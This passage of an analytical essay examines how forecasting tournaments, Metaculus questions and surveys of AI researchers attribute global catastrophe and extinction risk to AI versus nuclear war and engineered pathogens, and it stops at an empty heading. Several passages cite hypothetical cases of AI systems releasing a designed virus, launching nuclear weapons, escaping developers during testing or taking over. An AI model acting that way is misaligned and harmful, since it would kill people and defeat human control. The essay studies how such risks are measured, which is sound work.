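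The nuclear question covers deaths of which nuclear weapons are "the direct or proximate cause". The weapons are a proximate cause of an event only if it would have been impossible or extremely unlikely without them and they were substantially involved within the year before it. To apply this test, FRI suggests imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the event would still have been about as likely, they were not a proximate cause. Deaths from the blasts and from a nuclear winter both count, and a panel of experts settles disputes.

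The one-year limit rules out very distant causes. It works well for weapons, which do their harm soon after someone uses them. But AI can contribute years before anyone dies, by designing something that people then store or by changing the balance of power between two states.

The AI question needs a similar rule, because "cause" can mean many things when applied to AI. Hadshar's short version of the extinction question asks whether AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The closest thing to a definition comes from a later FRI project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which asked about the same fall in population "with AI being a proximate cause". The "a" leaves room for other causes, and "proximate cause" is the term FRI defined for nuclear weapons. It therefore seems fair to try the nuclear definition on AI, though the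 2022 forecasters may have had something looser in mind.

The wording for pathogens is simpler. FRI asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to "be the cause of death" of a given share of humanity. An engineered virus that kills enough people meets that description regardless of who designed it or what software they used.

| Event | Nuclear question | Engineered-pathogen question | AI question, using the nuclear test | Times it counts |
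|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI warning system sets off a nuclear war the same day | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| AI rivalry sours relations for ten years, then leaders start a nuclear war themselves | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Terrorists release a virus six months after AI designs it | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Terrorists release the same virus after storing it for three years | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| An AI system designs and releases a virus on its own | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
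| In a war without AI, nuclear weapons kill 6% of humanity and an engineered virus kills another 6% | Unclear | Unclear | No | 0 or 2 |

The nuclear war in the first row counts as both nuclear and AI, but only with a small change to the test. Imagining that a bomb had failed is a good way to find out whether it mattered, but this doesn't work for a warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, because its failure caused the war. For AI, the test should be what would have happened if the system had been switched off. If nervous leaders would probably have launched anyway, the war counts only as nuclear.

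The two terrorist attacks use the same virus and kill the same people, and AI was equally necessary to both. Only one counts as an AI catastrophe, because the attackers in the other kept the virus in a freezer for longer. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks a serious bioweapons plot would take several years from design to release should leave most of the risk from such plots out of the AI figure.

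In the last row, the answer depends on what the test applies to. If it applies to each death separately, neither weapon kills 10% of humanity, so the catastrophe belongs in the total but appears under no cause. If it applies to the catastrophe as a whole, both weapons were needed to reach 10%, so the catastrophe appears under both.

If AI starts such a war, it could be a proximate cause of all the deaths, so the war would count as an AI catastrophe even if it did not count as a catastrophe for either weapon. A threshold can raise AI's count relative to the weapons' counts in this way because AI can act through several hazards at once.

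FRI also asked narrower questions about bioweapons. One set covers attacks by states and the other covers attacks by non-state actors, meaning any individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government. Terrorists who use AI are non-state actors, but Williams suggests that an AI system that deliberately releases a pathogen might fit neither set. The resulting plague could then count under both AI and engineered pathogens, but not under the bioweapon questions.

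FRI used a different solution for laboratory leaks, where investigators may never agree on what happened. If a panel gives a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of a leak. This accounts for uncertainty about the cause, but it would not help with the AI-designed virus, where everyone could agree on the facts and still disagree about how much of the catastrophe to attribute to AI.

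### What the forecasters counted as AI risk

The teams' written arguments show that many participants included indirect routes in their AI forecasts. The documents Hadshar quotes mention engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, nanobots, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet. One team wrote that many forecasters had cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another worried that overconfident armed forces would use AI in strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely.

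They did not all have superintelligence in mind. One team listed ordinary, specialised AI used "in areas with existing catastrophic risks", such as war, nuclear material and pathogens. Another team described a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, passes a test in which it launches nuclear weapons, and then launches them for real on 1 May, using the military parades as cover. Classified by weapon, this would count as a nuclear war, but the team gave it as a reason to expect an AI catastrophe.

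Other participants thought these routes unlikely. One team saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, since nuclear warfare is slow enough for people to make the decisions. Another thought that AI might make a nuclear first strike less feasible, and might speed up work on vaccines as well as on bioweapons. These are good reasons to lower a forecast of nuclear war or pandemics, but weaker reasons to lower a forecast of catastrophes caused by AI, unless the forecaster was estimating AI's net effect, as Ord's formula for risk factors does.

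FRI's funders feared that a long discussion of how to kill billions of people with a virus might inspire someone to try it. FRI therefore kept questions about pathogens that cause catastrophe or extinction out of the main tournament and asked them only in surveys before and after it, without written explanations. (Participants did discuss pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity.) As a result, no team document records whether anyone forecasting engineered pandemics included those that AI makes possible or left them to the AI question.

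There is slight evidence that the biological experts' estimates already include some AI risk. Williams found that these experts gave higher chances than superforecasters of engineered pathogens killing a large part of humanity, although the two groups were fairly close on specific routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists. She suggests that either one or both groups did not make their answers consistent, or the experts had in mind a route FRI never asked about, such as release by an AI. But only seven biological experts answered the final survey, so inconsistent answers could easily explain the difference.

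### AI's share of the total

The table below gives the medians for 2100. The superforecasters' totals come from Hadshar and the experts' from the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column divides one median by the other.

| Outcome by 2100 | Group | AI | All causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | Experts | 12% | 20% | 60% |
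| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
| Extinction | Experts | 3% | 6% | 50% |

AI's share of the superforecasters' total risk is higher for extinction than for catastrophe, as one would expect if AI is better than other hazards at killing the last survivors. In the experts' forecasts, AI's share is lower for extinction. It would be surprising if the experts believed this on reflection, and the drop may result from how the share is calculated. Their AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists, while their totals appear to come from experts in every field, so a biologist who worries little about AI could affect the total without affecting the AI figure.

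AI's share is also sensitive to rounding in the superforecasters' total for extinction, which is 1%, a number that people often use to mean "very unlikely". If the median had been 0.8%, AI's share would be 48%, and if it had been 1.5%, 25%. The AI figure also depends on who is asked. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, put the same threshold to users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 76 of them arrived at 2%, between the estimates of the tournament's two groups.

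Dividing one median by another can mislead even when both come from a single group and every answer is exact. Suppose three forecasters consider only AI and nuclear war, and none of them double-counts.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 7% | 8% | 12.5% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 3% | 67% |
| C | 6% | 3% | 9% | 67% |
| **Median** | **2%** | **3%** | **8%** | **67%** |

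Each person's figures add up, but the medians come from different people and together do not describe anyone's view. The medians for the two causes add up to 5% while the median total is 8%, which makes it look as if the forecasters had left out a large third cause. Dividing the median for AI by the median total gives 25%, though two of the three people put AI's share at 67%.

The problem is probably smaller for the tournament's medians than for these. FRI reports that participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological risk and nuclear weapons. If forecasters ranked in the same order on every question, the same person would give the median answer each time, and the problem would disappear. The correlation was high but not perfect, so AI's shares of total risk in the tournament are approximate. To calculate them properly, one would divide each forecaster's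 AI figure by that person's total and take the median of the results.

AI's share of the risk also depends on the period. Among superforecasters, AI accounts for about 1% of catastrophic risk up to 2030, 19% up to 2050 and 24% up to 2100. For extinction risk, its share is 1%, 10% and 38%. These forecasters saw nuclear war as a present danger and AI as one that would mostly arrive later. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

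### Comparing the separate risks with the total

Unlike Ord's table, the superforecasters' figures can be checked for double counting, because FRI asked about the total separately. If forecasters counted many catastrophes under two causes, their estimates for the individual causes should add up to more than their estimate of the total.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
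| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum of the causes** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Total, asked separately** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

FRI's own name for the last cause is "non-anthropogenic", but at 0.05% it can hardly include natural pandemics, which got 1%.

For catastrophes, the sum of the listed causes is 1.07 percentage points below the total. This does not rule out double-counting, because the total equals that sum, minus any overlap, plus whatever the list leaves out. If there is no overlap, the missing causes come to 1.07 points, but if 1 point of AI-triggered wars and AI-designed plagues appears under two causes, they come to 2.07. The list has no entry for climate change, nanotechnology or unforeseen dangers, so both figures are plausible, and the total alone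 is not enough to work out the overlap.

The gap is much larger for extinction. The named causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. AI makes up 81% of the named causes but 38% of the total, so the choice of denominator changes its share by 43 percentage points, compared with seven in Ord's table. Superforecasters may have thought that more than half of the risk lay outside the list, but it seems at least as likely that they gave tiny, careful estimates for each cause and then a round 1% for the total. If the rest of the total comes from new technologies that AI might speed up, much of it could be attributed to AI on a but-for count, but there is no way to tell from the tournament.

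Another problem is that the biological rows come from the survey after the tournament, which not everyone answered. The superforecasters who did answer gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction, well below the 0.38% for the whole group. Adding the survey's figures for pathogens to the tournament's figures for AI therefore combines estimates from two somewhat different groups.

One could build a similar sum for experts by adding up the specialists' estimates for each risk. For extinction, the AI specialists gave 3% and the seven biological experts gave 1.01%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement reports that the nuclear experts gave 0.55%. These add up to about 4.6%, compared with the experts' estimate of 6% for total extinction risk. Because a different group answered for each risk, the sum could easily miss mixed cases or count them twice.

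The figures do put an upper limit on how much the counting rule could add to AI's share of the risk. If the superforecasters' AI figure left out every nuclear war and engineered pandemic, and all of those depended on AI, counting them as AI risk would raise AI's share of catastrophic risk from 24% to 77%. Its share of extinction risk would rise only from 38% to 46%, because these forecasters thought nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens were very unlikely to kill nearly everyone. The choice of counting rule therefore matters much more for catastrophic risk than for extinction risk.

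There is no such limit in the other direction, because most of the means the teams listed have their own headings. If forecasters classified each catastrophe strictly by the weapon used, AI's share could fall to almost nothing.

The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the greater risk. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 33 times as large as his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear weapons was about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen. If AI raised each risk by the same percentage, it would add the most to total risk through pandemics on Ord's estimates and through nuclear war on the superforecasters'.

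Participants also divided money and researchers among causes, and they gave AI more than its share of the risk would suggest. According to Hadshar, both groups gave AI the largest part of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the survey after the tournament, when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They probably favored AI in the other cases because they thought its existing funding was too low.

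### The question that assumed AGI by 2070

In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or AI systems that change the world about as much as those would. In a second version of the question, FRI replaced AGI with "transformative AI", which it defined as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak.

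| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar labels all of these "AI extinction risk" and concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast if AGI arrives by 2070. But the conditional question, which she also quotes, is "What is the probability of human extinction" and names no cause, so extinction from an asteroid in 2090 would count. She is therefore comparing a forecast of extinction from AI with a forecast of extinction from any cause if AGI arrives by 2070, and some of the increase could come from the change of question.

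The full group of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, without any assumption about AGI. The superforecasters who answered the survey also put it at 1% when assuming AGI. For experts, both figures are 6%. Taken literally, these estimates imply the strange result that the arrival of machines that can do every human job would not change the risk of extinction.

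Hardly any of the participants can have believed that. The survey respondents were less worried about AI than the full group, so their estimate for all causes may have been below 1%. Many probably took the question to be about AI, since it came with a definition of AGI.

That reading has difficulties too. Someone who puts AI extinction at 0.225% overall and at 1% given AGI by 2070 must put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%. The same calculation gives the AI experts at most 33%, but one team wrote that most experts expected AGI within one to three decades. The medians may not be consistent with each other, or some of the experts' 6% may have been for other causes.

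A question about extinction that names no cause could be very useful for measuring AI's indirect contribution. It covers every extinction, so nobody has to decide whether to attribute a plague to AI or to biology. But measuring the contribution also requires the chance of extinction if AGI does *not* arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7% chance of extinction overall, 1% with AGI, and a 50% chance of AGI. The chance without AGI must then be 0.4%, since the average of 1% and 0.4% is 0.7%. By Ord's formula for risk factors, AGI contributes 0.3 of the 0.7 points, or 43%, which includes its effects on war and disease as well as any disasters it prevents. These numbers are invented because FRI didn't ask for the chance of extinction without AGI.

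### How accurate the forecasters have been

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

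The results so far don't justify preferring the superforecasters' 24% for AI's share of catastrophic risk because of their track record, or the experts' 60% because of their knowledge. They also can't show which group was right about mixed cases, because none of the events they cover came close to being a catastrophe with a disputed cause.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither side had moved the other much. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. It would also fit a real disagreement about what AI will do after 2030, which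 short-range questions barely cover.

Participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to be less worried about AI. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, about a quarter of the superforecaster median. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the AI expert median. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This was partly because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. High scorers gave lower probabilities for every cause, so AI's *share* of the total may fall much less than its probability.

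The phrasing of a question can have a larger effect than any of this. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI staff member, replying to comments on the institute's announcement, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, though nobody had tested them. Such an effect would change AI's share of the total risk only if it changed the AI estimate and the total by different factors.

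Someone who trusts both groups equally still has to decide how to combine their estimates. Averaging their probabilities of catastrophe gives 7.1% for AI out of a total of 14.5%, a share of 49%. Averaging the two groups' AI shares instead gives 42%.

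## Metaculus's questions on what would cause a global catastrophe

The tournament's participants estimated the risk from each cause separately. Metaculus, whose users earn points for accurate forecasts, asks what would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Each answer is a share of the total risk, so readers can find AI's share without dividing one median by another. The shares add up to 132% in one archived snapshot, but they would add up to 100% if every catastrophe had one cause and the same people answered every question consistently.

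### How the series works

The Ragnarök series began on 11 October 2018, when Metaculus user Tamay posted *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), which asks about a catastrophe of the same size as the tournament's. The questions that opened two days later assume that such a catastrophe happens. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether it will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode", and companion questions ask the same about nuclear war, biotechnology, nanotechnology, and climate change or geoengineering. Questions about natural pandemics and "other risks" came later. Another group asks whether each kind of catastrophe, if it happens, will cut the population by at least 95%, which would be close to extinction.

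Multiplying the answers gives a probability for each kind of catastrophe. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post from around early 2025, takes a 33% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 40% chance that AI would be responsible, and gets 13.2%, close to the 12% from the tournament's AI experts. Metaculus users also gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, which puts the chance of near-extinction from AI at 6.6%.

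### What counts as an AI failure

The AI question covers a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". This definition mentions neither misuse nor war, and it doesn't require a malfunction, although the title's "failure-mode" suggests one. Whether a catastrophe counts therefore depends on "principally". A takeover by AI systems clearly counts. If terrorists get a working virus out of a chatbot that does what they ask, most people would probably say that the attack resulted principally from the terrorists. A nuclear war that starts because an AI warning system misreads a radar track is harder to classify, since the war also required the missiles and, probably, a leader who believed the warning.

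The word "deployment" is awkward too. A strict reading excludes a system that escapes while its developers are still testing it, though few forecasters can have meant it that strictly.

Other forecasting questions are clearer about whether misuse counts. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes several on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money. One set excludes disasters caused by an AI system following an authorised person's orders. Another question excludes AI that helps someone develop a weapon but takes no part in the decision to use it. A third counts misuse and use in conflict, and traders put the chance of AI causing a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 at 32%. They gave a lower chance to an AI disaster that kills 100,000 people before 2029, in a question that excluded misuse. The post suggests that traders thought malicious use of AI, or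 economic damage by AI, was more likely than AI killing on that scale by its own decisions.

lbiii's Metaculus question on whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people is clearer. It has a but-for test with a one-year limit, like the tournament's rule for nuclear weapons. An AI-designed virus could pass that test, but the same virus might count as biotechnology under the Ragnarok question. A user who answers both should therefore include more kinds of catastrophe in the answer about extinction than in the answer about AI's share.

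### How AI's share has changed

AI's share was 35% in autumn 2024, with 368 forecasters, according to Tamay's question page. It had fallen to 25% by June 2026, when Metaculus listed 468 forecasters. Most of the fall happened over a few months in 2025. The table combines AI's share with the other two kinds of question.

| | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI's share | AI catastrophe | Near-extinction if AI causes a catastrophe | Near-extinction from AI |
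|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 30% | 35% | 10.5% | 68% | 7.1% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 13.2% | 50% | 6.6% |
| October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 9.5% | 30% | 2.8% |

New forecasters can't explain the drop in the median. Around the turn of 2024–25, Metaculus had 380 forecasters on the AI question and a median of 36.9%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. By August 2025, it had 35 more forecasters and a median of 25%, and the middle half ran from 10% to 50%. Even if all 35 had answered zero, they would have shifted an unweighted median by only about 18 places in the ranked list of answers. Either many earlier forecasters revised their answers, or a few active ones had a large effect because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.

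The probability of an AI catastrophe fell from 10.5% to 9.5% over the year to October 2025, a smaller drop than in AI's share. The implied risk from other causes rose from 19.5% to about 25.5%, which suggests that users had become more worried about them. The answers about nuclear war don't show this, since its share also fell, from 26% in October 2024 to 22% in mid-2025. Biotechnology or pandemics may account for the increase, but it is at least as likely that different users raised the total and lowered AI's share.

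### Why the shares add up to 132%

The archived snapshot has one answer for each of the seven causes. The last column scales the answers down so they add up to 100%.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 26% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 23% |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 20% |
| Other risks | 21% | 16% |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | 8% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 5% |
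| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2% |
| **Total** | **132%** | **100%** |

Without biotechnology the shares already come to 105%. Double-counting is an obvious possible explanation. If each double-counted catastrophe appears under two causes, forecasters must have counted about a third of all catastrophes twice. If AI were always one of the two, 32 of its 34 points would also have to appear under another cause. That is conceivable, because an AI system needs some means of killing people, and the list includes viruses and nuclear weapons. But forecasters who counted this way would have had to ignore the word "principally", since a catastrophe can hardly result principally from two things.

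The answers may also conflict because different people answered each question. Around the time 380 people had forecast AI's share, the nanotechnology question had 175 forecasts and the "other risks" question had 30. People who answer a question about unnamed risks may be the ones who take those risks seriously, which would raise the estimate. Separate groups of forecasters can easily contradict each other. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, Manifold traders once gave AI a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 but a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000, even though any outcome that meets the first condition also meets the second. On Metaculus, "other risks" can't be the whole problem, because the remaining shares still add up to 111%.

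Using medians probably makes the excess look smaller here, because a few very high answers raise a mean more than a median. If the same people answered every question and each person's shares came to 100%, the means would add up to exactly 100%, but the medians might not. In autumn 2024 the AI question had a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2%, and the nuclear question had a median of 26% and a mean of 30.3%. Using means for these two causes would add about 9.5 points to the sum.

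The remaining explanation is that more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2035 and an engineered pandemic in 2070. If forecasters allowed for this, a sum of 132% means that they expected a century with at least one catastrophe to have catastrophes from 1.32 different causes on average.

Repeat catastrophes could explain roughly half of the extra 32 points. Assuming a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe, independent causes, and the same relative sizes as in the snapshot, the shares add up to about 117%. Repeats would explain more of the excess if one catastrophe made another more likely, and less if the first one often killed nearly everybody.

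Few people probably thought this way, because the wording "If a global catastrophe occurs, will *it* be due to" AI suggests a single event. It seems more likely that the causes overlap somewhat and that separate groups of forecasters gave very inconsistent answers.

Whether to scale AI's 34% down to 26% depends on what explains the excess. Scaling makes sense if every answer is too high by the same factor. But if the excess comes from AI-assisted pandemics that forecasters counted under both AI and biotechnology, 34% could be a good estimate of the share of catastrophes that involve AI, and scaling it down would remove some of AI's indirect contribution.

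### Counting the first catastrophe or any catastrophe

Asking what will cause the *first* global catastrophe would remove the repeats. Only one catastrophe can come first, so the shares would add up to 100%, apart from events with mixed causes. But each cause's share would depend on how early catastrophes from other causes happen. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 75, so a rise in fatal heart attacks reduces cancer deaths even if cancer is as dangerous as before.

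Suppose an AI catastrophe can happen only before 2060 and an engineered pandemic only after 2060. Suppose also that the pandemic has a 25% chance of happening whether or not the AI catastrophe does, and that enough people would survive the AI catastrophe for a pandemic to be possible.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Which catastrophes count | AI | Pandemic | At least one | AI's share | Pandemic's share |
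|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any by 2100 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 63% |
| 20% | First only | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | Any by 2100 | 60% | 25% | 70% | 86% | 36% |
| 60% | First only | 60% | 10% | 70% | 86% | 14% |

When only the first catastrophe counts, a pandemic counts only if AI has not already caused a catastrophe. If the risk from AI is 20%, the measured risk from pandemics is 0.8 × 25% = 20%. If the risk from AI is 60%, the measured risk from pandemics is 0.4 × 25% = 10%, half as much, even though pandemics are as likely as before. Conversely, a safety measure that cut AI risk from 60% to 20% would appear to double the risk from pandemics.

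Counting any catastrophe keeps the pandemic at 25%, but the shares then add up to more than 100%, and the excess grows as the risks grow. This rule also works only if people survive the earlier catastrophe. If the AI catastrophe killed everyone, no later pandemic could count under either rule, and the pandemic's figure would fall to 20% or 10%. Competing risks are therefore unavoidable in estimates of extinction.

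A rule that counted only the first catastrophe would probably increase AI's share of the risk. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that Metaculus users' median date for an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, was between 2035 and 2037. The rule would most reduce the shares of dangers that might take until the 2080s to mature. It wouldn't reduce nuclear war's share much, since a nuclear war could happen before any of the others. AI's indirect contribution complicates this, because AI could bring a pandemic forward from 2080 to 2040 and so change which catastrophe comes first.

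An early AI catastrophe could also make later ones truly less likely. The post suggests that it might provoke strict regulation or closer cooperation between countries. A fall in the measured risk from pandemics could then be partly real, but answers to a question about the first catastrophe could not show how much of the fall was real.

### How much the forecasts can show

The questions close on 1 January 2100. Some Metaculus users have joked that the best strategy for questions about extinction is to answer as low as possible, because nobody will be around to deduct points for a wrong answer. One forum reply estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a user will be alive then, and a 15% chance that a surviving user will care about the points. The combined probability is about 1 in 11,000, so the points give users almost no incentive either to cheat or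 to be accurate. One of the site's scores depends on the forecast that stands at a set time, and for the AI question Metaculus lists that time as 14 October 2018, the day after the question opened.

Any forecaster who does shade an answer downwards probably distorts the estimate of total risk more than AI's share of it. The total comes from a question about whether many people will die, and a low answer is rewarded if the world survives. Answers about the cause can be tested only if a catastrophe happens and someone is still running the website afterwards. Most people who answer those questions presumably do so out of interest, which gives them a decent reason to be honest but little reason to revisit an answer from 2019.

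In September 2023, forecasts weighted by users' track records put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 6.2% for AI, 2.9% for nuclear war and 1.5% for biotechnology. AI accounted for 49% of the total across the seven causes, compared with 34% in the unweighted snapshot, and for 93% of the total for near-extinction. Users with better records seem to have thought a catastrophe less likely overall, but more likely to come from AI if it happened. As with the superforecasters, though, those records cover only short-range questions.

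The answers about near-extinction are the least reliable. The forecast chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people fell in one year from 68%, the figure on Tamay's page for that question, to 30%. Little that happened in AI during that year would justify such a large fall. AI's share of 25% could easily be 10 points too high or too low for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so we can't tell from it whether forecasters included indirect routes.

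AI's lead over nuclear war is more robust at the higher threshold. Metaculus users gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity. Even with the lowest of the recent AI figures, 25% and 30%, near-extinction is about seven times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. As in the tournament, the counting rule therefore matters more at the lower threshold, where moving AI-triggered nuclear wars between the two headings could change AI's share by up to 22 percentage points.

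## Surveys that ask AI researchers about AI risk

Metaculus and the tournament ask about AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, so forecasters have to decide which category to put an AI-designed virus in. Surveys of AI researchers start with AI and ask what harm it might do. They treat weapons and wars involving AI as kinds of AI risk, and they have no separate pandemic category for the virus. The wording still affects how much of that harm respondents count.

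### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which 15% of those contacted (2,778 people) answered. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This outcome is close to Ord's idea of existential catastrophe, and it includes AI takeovers that leave people alive, which the tournament left out.

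The survey had three versions of this question. The broad version named "future AI advances" as the cause, and the narrow version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the broad version with a 100-year limit.

| Cause named in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
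| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* lists the results as forthcoming. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, still uses the 2023 figures for comparison. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and their mean answer to a slightly reworded version of the broad question was 50.5% before the event.

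### Why the narrow question should not have the higher answer

In both years the median for the narrow question is twice the median for the broad one. From a single person, those answers would be incoherent. Any extinction caused by losing control of AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances, so

$$P(\text{loss of control causes it}) \le P(\text{AI advances cause it}).$$

The right-hand side also includes attacks by terrorists whose AI does exactly what they ask, and wars that AI makes more likely. If the estimates of everyone in a group satisfy the inequality, the group's median and mean estimates do too.

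No respondent contradicted themselves, because none saw more than one version. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of respondents so that it can ask more questions in total, and these groups can differ by chance. Grace (2022) found the 2022 medians "weirdly" ordered and suggested that chance might be the reason, since the typical answer lay near the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to choose round numbers, so a few different answers can double the median.

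The 2023 median is just as fragile. Of the 661 people who saw the narrow question, roughly 340 (about 51.4%) answered 10% or more. If ten of them had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

The means are harder to explain away. In 2023 they differ by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{26^2}{661} + \frac{23^2}{1321}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points},$$

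where 26 and 23 are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers. If the two versions really had the same average, luck would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points could more easily be luck, because the groups were much smaller. But it goes in the same direction, and the wording itself probably raised the answers.

Asking specifically about people's inability to control AI could have raised the estimates for several reasons. Naming a route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine, and people often judge a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may have thought the question asked how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control AI. Inability to control AI is also a partial form of "disempowerment", which the question counts as an outcome. The 100-year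 limit also narrows the question, but it doesn't describe a route to disaster, and with it the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it should for a narrower question.

Another question in the same survey shows a larger effect of format. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. One would expect more than 16.2%, since the question assumes very powerful AI and its worst category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment.

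Some respondents may have expected weaker AI to cause the catastrophe first, for example by helping someone make a pathogen, but that can't explain much of the gap. If the chance of such powerful AI were 90%, the chance of an AI catastrophe in the other 10% of cases would have to be 81% to bring the average up to 16.2%. It seems more likely that people give a disaster a lower probability when they have to leave room for the alternatives. The same effect may have helped push Metaculus's shares above 100%, since Metaculus asked about each cause separately.

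### Reading the gap as indirect risk

Subtracting the narrow answer from the broad one does not show how large the risk from misuse, war and AI's other indirect effects is. With the 2023 figures, the difference is −5 percentage points using medians and −3.2 using means, and a probability cannot be negative.

It also doesn't show that AI researchers consider the indirect risk negligible. In 2023, 73% of the 1,345 respondents who saw a list of worrying scenarios thought that AI helping dangerous groups make "powerful tools", such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only false information and the manipulation of public opinion worried more of them. However, respondents rated their concern, and Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

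Coherent answers would help but would not isolate AI's indirect contribution. Suppose the same people gave 12% for AI advances and 8% for loss of control. The remaining 4 points would include pandemics started by terrorists with AI's help, wars that AI escalated, and dictators who used AI to stay in power forever. Some of the 8 points would come from AI systems that kill people with a virus or with nuclear weapons. The two questions separate catastrophes roughly by whether people or AI systems cause them, so measuring how much of the risk involves pandemics would require a third question.

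### The MIT and Queensland study

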